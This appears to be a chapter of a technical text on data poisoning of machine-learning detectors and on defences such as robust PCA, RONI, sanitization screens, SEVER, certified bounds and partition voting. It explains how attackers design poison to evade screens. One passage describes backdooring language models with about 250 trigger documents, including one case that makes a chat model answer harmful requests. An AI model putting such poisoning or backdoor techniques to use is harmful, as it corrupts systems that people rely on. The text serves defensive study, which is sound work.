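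The rule excludes components with large spikes, so it would reject the flipped direction in the example, where the poison lies 3.03 standard deviations out. But an attacker who flips a coin to decide when to add chaff would not trigger it, because chaff that is present in half of the intervals lies only one standard deviation from its own mean.

Ringberg and colleagues also found a case of accidental poisoning. A short but drastic event on Geant in November 2005 added so much variance that it entered one of the first components, and the detector largely missed it. A robust method might help with such events, but Nelson did not test this. Someone must still choose K for ANTIDOTE. Nelson also cites Brauckhoff and colleagues, who blamed the sensitivity on PCA not accounting for how traffic in one interval depends on earlier intervals. They proposed a method that does, but its resistance to poisoning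 had not yet been tested.

### An attacker who knows about the repair

In the Abilene experiments, the attackers designed their chaff for the ordinary detector or for no specific detector. Nelson listed the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question. He thought no attack was likely to defeat ANTIDOTE completely, because it is built on robust estimators.

The example with two features suggests how an attacker might do better. The attacker again controls 10% of the points but places them at ±3 on the second axis instead of ±10. The table gives the largest flood that passes when honest traffic is at its average.

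| Poison | Ordinary PCA with Q-statistic | Greatest MAD with Laplace threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% at ±10 | unlimited | 2.8 |
| 10% at ±3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

Points at ±3 do not turn the ordinary principal component, since the variances are 8.1 and 1.8, but they turn the direction of greatest MAD by 38 degrees. The residual then includes only 78% of the flood. It also includes part of the daily cycle, which raises the threshold. As a result, the attacker can send a flood almost three times as large as before poisoning without exceeding the threshold.

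This calculation covers only two features. The MAD is only 5% larger in the tilted direction than along the first axis, so chance could reverse the order in a small data set. The result still suggests that tests with chaff designed to maximise variance may make ANTIDOTE look stronger than it is.

Later research on robust PCA has mostly addressed other questions. Paffenroth, Kay and Servi (2018), in *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks*, built a different robust detector for captured network traffic. It detected a type of attack absent from its training data, which tests whether a detector recognises new intrusions but not whether it withstands deliberate poisoning. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, studied PCA theoretically when an adversary makes small changes to inputs during training or use. This setting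 is closer to an attacker who alters many intervals slightly, but the paper does not test ANTIDOTE. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) recommends robust PCA for training data with arbitrary corruption. The Abilene results do not fully support that recommendation when chaff is spread over half the week.

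## Screening training data and proving a limit on damage

ANTIDOTE left the attacker's chaff in its training data and relied on robust estimates to limit the effect. A defender can also try to remove poison before training, an approach called screening or data sanitization. Screens often stop attackers who have not planned for them but do much worse against those who have. Some researchers have therefore looked for certificates, proofs that no attack of a given size can do more than a stated amount of damage.

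### Testing the effect of each message

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes works because the filter trains on every message that the user marks as spam. As a remedy, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tries out each new message before the filter may learn from it:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate test set from trusted mail.
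2. Train the filter on the small set and count the test messages it classifies correctly.
3. Add the new message to the training set, retrain and count again.
4. Repeat with other random samples and average the change.
5. Discard the new message if it makes the results worse by more than a set limit.

Their tests used 20 training messages, half of them spam, and 50 test messages, with five repetitions. The training set has to be small for one message to have a visible effect. Under the SpamBayes formula, a word that occurs in three of ten legitimate messages and in no spam scores 0.13, and a single dictionary message raises this to 0.29. In a training set of 10,000 messages, the score of a word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and in no spam would rise only from 0.02 to 0.07.

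RONI significantly reduced the damage from the dictionary attack, which affects almost any legitimate message, including those in the test set. It is poorly suited to stopping the attack that hides one competitor's bid. Spam that names the competitor and its products hardly changes how the filter classifies 50 test messages that never mention them, so RONI is unlikely to discard it. This gap is serious because the attacker does not need to know the bid well. Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who guessed only 30% of a message's words and sent 300 e-mails changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

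An attacker could also split the dictionary into many short messages. Each one would affect only a few words in the test set, and the defender cannot set the limit so low that RONI rejects ordinary spam. The method also needs several retrainings for every new message, which takes little computation for a filter that counts words but a lot for a large neural network.

### Letting slices of time vote

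RONI needs trusted data, which many operators of network detectors do not have. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed a screen that needs none. The defender cuts the training period into short slices, trains a small model on each, and runs every model on all the training data. The defender then discards the items that too many models flag and trains the final detector on the rest. The method assumes that an attack occupies only a few of the slices, so that models from the other slices can outvote the poisoned ones.

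Suppose the outbound traffic monitor trains on everything it records, and an attacker sends enough data on Wednesday to keep the total at 300 megabytes a minute all day. Without screening, the week's mean rises from 100 to about 129. If a separate model is trained on each day's data, Wednesday's model accepts this traffic but the other six reject it, so the mean of the remaining data stays at 100.

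The attacker does better if he spreads his traffic over the whole week. If he raises one minute in ten to 140 megabytes every day, all seven models accept the poisoned minutes, and the final centre is 104, the same as without a screen. Kloft and Laskov's analysis of running averages implies that points every model accepts can still move the average.

The length of the slices determines which legitimate events pass the screening. A nightly two-hour backup occurs in every daily slice, so models that learn their own radius can all accept it. With three-hour slices, only one model in eight was trained on the backup, and the others outvote it. An operator can also compare models from several networks, which helps if the attacker has poisoned only one of them.

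### Poison designed to pass the screen

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common screens. These discard points that

- lie far from the centre of their class, such as spam or legitimate mail;
- lie far from that centre along the line between the two classes;
- have a large error under a model trained on all the data;
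- lie far from the main directions of variation, as in the PCA detector;
- lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

The earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried were not designed to evade these screens, and none did. The team then built three attacks that evaded all five screens. Adding three poison points for every 100 clean ones raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

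The nearest-neighbour screen fails because the attacker can place poison points close together. If six of them share one location, each has five neighbours at distance zero, however far the group lies from the rest of the data. When a screen depends less on a few points, the attacker looks for the most harmful points that stay within its limits.

To pass the screen based on error, the attacker chooses a bad model that he wants the defender to learn. He then calculates poison that this model fits well and that leads training to produce that model. The defender trains on the poisoned data, gets the bad model, and keeps the poison because its errors under that model are small.

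Koh and colleagues also report that a stronger regularization penalty can make a model more vulnerable overall, even though it reduces the effect of any single point. A flexible model can fit a small group of poison points without changing much elsewhere, but a more constrained one may have to fit the honest data less well to do so. The penalty in these experiments pulled the weights towards zero rather than towards an expert's estimate of the right values.

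Their attacker had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the defender's method and the test set. The defender was also fully automatic, and a person might have noticed some of the poisoned messages. Even so, 3% poison made the error rate eight times as high, so passing these screens is weak evidence that data is clean.

### Filtering by gradients

These screens mostly judge points one at a time, while the poison does its damage as a group. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, adapted the high-dimensional filter to look for groups that pull a model in the same direction. A training example's pull is its gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the error on that example. SEVER works as follows:

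1. Train the model on all the remaining data.
2. Calculate each example's gradient gᵢ and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

Poison tends to stand out because training stops where all the pulls cancel. Suppose a share ε of the data is poison and has moved the model to a point where honest examples pull back with an average strength g. The poison must balance them, so each poison point pulls on average (1 − ε)/ε times as hard in the opposite direction. At ε = 3%, this is about 32 times as hard. The difference between the two groups adds

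g² (1 − ε)/ε

to the variance of the gradients, or about 32g². If SEVER finds no direction with a variance much above the honest level σ², then g cannot be much larger than σ√(ε/(1 − ε)).

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form, with an error of order σ√ε regardless of the number of features. It requires honest gradients to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. It limits only the size of the average gradient that remains on the honest data after training. For a convex loss, which has no false minima, a small gradient means that the model is close to the best one, but a neural network can have a small gradient and still be a poor solution.

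SEVER was tested on 4,137 Enron messages with more than 5,000 word features, using 96 variants of the attack by Koh and colleagues. Error on clean data was 3%. With one poison message per 100 clean ones, SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, while the worst errors of the other defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. With three per 100, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5%.

Six of the 48 attacks at this level caused that failure because of how the classifier's loss function works. An example that the model classifies correctly by a clear margin has zero loss and therefore no gradient. Some poison points were initially classified this way, so SEVER could not detect them. After SEVER removed other points and retrained the model, the model misclassified these points and their scores rose. Diakonikolas and colleagues had stopped after two rounds. With a third round, no attack caused an error above 7.4%.

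This is much better than 24%, although the experimenters chose the third round after seeing the failures. They also based the number of removals on the true amount of poison, which a real defender does not know. SEVER had to discard about a tenth of all messages to handle 3% poison, because the poison might be concentrated in the smaller class.

### Many points with small changes

An attacker can also make each poison point less suspicious and send more of them. Moving 5% of the data by four standard deviations shifts the mean by 0.2 standard deviations, and so does moving 20% of the data by one. A screen would easily find the first group, but points one standard deviation from the centre are common in honest data.

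The stealthy attacks that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues described in January 2026 make this trade in regression, where a model predicts a number. They argue that an attacker could realistically poison a large share of the data when it comes from sensors, because many devices from one supplier have the same weakness and compromising more of them takes little extra effort. Most of the defences did worse than no defence against the stealthiest poison, even though the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

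They also criticise the assumption that the defender knows how much of the data is poison. TRIM, for example, repeatedly trains on the part of the data that gives the smallest error. If a defender sets such a method to drop 5% of the data and the true share of poison is 20%, at least three quarters of the poison remains. If there is no poison, he loses the most unusual 5% of his honest data. They also argue that SEVER's guarantee depends on conditions that practical data rarely meets when the attacker is also trying to avoid detection.

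### A bound on the worst loss

Testing a screen against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang instead calculated a limit on the damage from every possible attack on a given screen. Their defender discards all points outside a permitted region F and trains on the rest. The attacker adds q poison points for each clean one. For any model θ, the loss after training is approximately at most

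(average loss of θ on clean data) + q × (largest loss of θ at any point in F)

Training picks the model with the smallest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total loss is no larger than that of any other model θ. For a fixed θ, the attacker raises this total most by putting all the poisoned points at the single location in F where θ has the largest loss.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any point in F. With three poison points per 100 clean ones, the bound is 0.03 + 0.03 × 2, or 0.09. With the paper's loss function, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so at most 9% of examples can be misclassified. If the screen admits points with a loss of up to 10, the bound rises to 0.33.

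To find a good θ, the algorithm alternates between finding the worst permitted point and adjusting the model to reduce its loss on that point. These worst points also form an attack. When that attack does almost as much damage as the bound allows, the defender knows the bound is tight.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on clean training data, and that the screen does not remove clean points that matter. The second assumption is a concern because a screen can make F small by discarding much of the clean data, and the bound does not count that loss.

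### Screens centred on trusted or poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues combined two of the screens that Koh's team later attacked, one based on a point's distance from the centre of its class and the other on its distance along the line between the two class centres. The defender knew the true centres in one version and calculated them from the poisoned data in the other. The table shows the error rates with 30 poison points per 100 clean ones, so that poison made up 23% of the enlarged training set.

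| Images | No poison | True centres, worst attack tried | True centres, certified limit | Poisoned centres, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1% | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |

If the defender calculates the centres from poisoned data, the attacker can move them and rotate the line between them. The screen then admits points it would have rejected, and these move the centres further. Both image datasets remained safe even with poisoned centres when there were at most five poison points per 100 clean ones. A defender who expects more poison should calculate the centres from trusted data or with a robust estimator.

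Screening with the true centres does not always prevent damage. On IMDB film reviews, an attack that added three poison reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%, although every poison review had passed such a screen. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker can use the irrelevant words to build reviews that do great damage while staying close to the centre. Security detectors that count words or byte sequences also have many irrelevant features, so the film reviews are probably a better guide to them than the images are.

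Steinhardt and colleagues intend designers to use the method to compare screens. Calculating the bound requires clean data, and the proof covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to neural networks.

### One poison point, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a certificate that works for neural networks and needs no clean data. They divide the training set into k parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote on every new input. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, assigns each example to a part based on that content alone, so adding a poison point cannot move any other example. Each added or removed point therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

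Suppose 101 models judge a file, and 71 vote that it is malicious and 30 that it is harmless. Twenty poison points can change at most 20 votes, which leaves 51 to 50, and the file is still malicious. The 21st could reverse the result. In general, with two classes and an odd number of models, the certificate is

(votes for the winner − votes for the loser − 1) / 2

or (71 − 30 − 1)/2 = 20 here. A file with a vote of 52 to 49 has a certificate of only 1. Changing an existing example counts as two points, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new one to another.

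Time-slice voting also trains many small models, but it uses their votes to choose data for one final model. Poison that survives the vote can then affect every later decision. Levine and Feizi never combine the parts of the training data, which makes their proof possible.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table shows how many training images an attacker can add or remove while at least half of the test images are still certain to be classified correctly.

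| Training images | Models | Images per model | Accuracy without poison | Points tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |

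The certificate covers up to about 0.8% of the training set for digits and 0.02% for the photographs. Using more models makes the certificate for photographs worse, because models trained on 200 photographs are often wrong and disagree with one another.

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of models. If a detector needs 1,000 examples to learn its task, 100,000 examples are enough for 100 models, which tolerate at most 50 poison points. According to a still-unproven claim in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no defence can do better than this by more than a constant factor if the models learn from as few examples as possible.

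If the attacker can change only the labels, the defender can tolerate more tampering. Levine and Feizi trained each model on all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part of the data. On the photographs, 1,000 such models reached an accuracy of 89.0% and tolerated 392 false labels.

Partition voting does not suit the traffic monitor, where the attacker alters existing totals. Raising the totals for one minute in ten changes 1,008 of the week's records, which counts as 2,016 points. The defender would need more than 4,000 models, each trained on two or three minutes of traffic.

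### A share or a count

The guarantee for partition voting is stated as a number of poison points, while the bound for the running average depends on the attacker's share of the data. The difference matters most when the training set is very large. Collecting more honest data forces the attacker to add more poison points if the attack needs a fixed share of the set, but it gives no protection if the attack needs only a fixed number.

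Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hidden response to a trigger like this is called a backdoor.

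The attack succeeded with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of a standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

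Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further. They taught the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000.

One likely reason is that honest text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the attacker supplies nearly everything the model learns about it. SpamBayes's scoring rule gives a word that occurs only in poisoned spam the same score however many other messages the filter has trained on. F-Secure's detector had the same problem with rare pairs of programs. In these attacks, ε is close to 100% in the part of the data that matters, so a defender should limit the number of poisoned examples, whereas the share is what to limit when protecting an average to which all the data contributes.

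The experiments cover only simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Training on more clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later safety training that commercial models receive.

Partition voting helps little at this scale. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, a defender would need at least 500 models, each trained on at most 0.2% of the text.

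### Damage outside the guarantee

A certificate holds only while the attacker stays within the assumed budget, and the method does not enforce that budget. If a malware detector trains on the last four weeks of files, a certificate for 20 points covers the whole four weeks, so an attacker who adds six files a week exceeds it in the fourth week. Each file he sends may also produce several training examples, such as when many customers report it.

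A limit on the average error also leaves individual messages unprotected. If at most 7% of 1,000 messages can be misclassified, that still allows 70 errors, and the attacker can try to make a competitor's bid one of them. Partition voting avoids this problem by giving each input its own certificate, but the certificate guarantees only that poison would not have changed the answer. If the models would have missed a new kind of malware even without poison, their wrong answer can still be certified.

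These guarantees also do not cover evasion in general, because an intruder can sometimes fool a model without poisoning it. Partition voting does protect against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.
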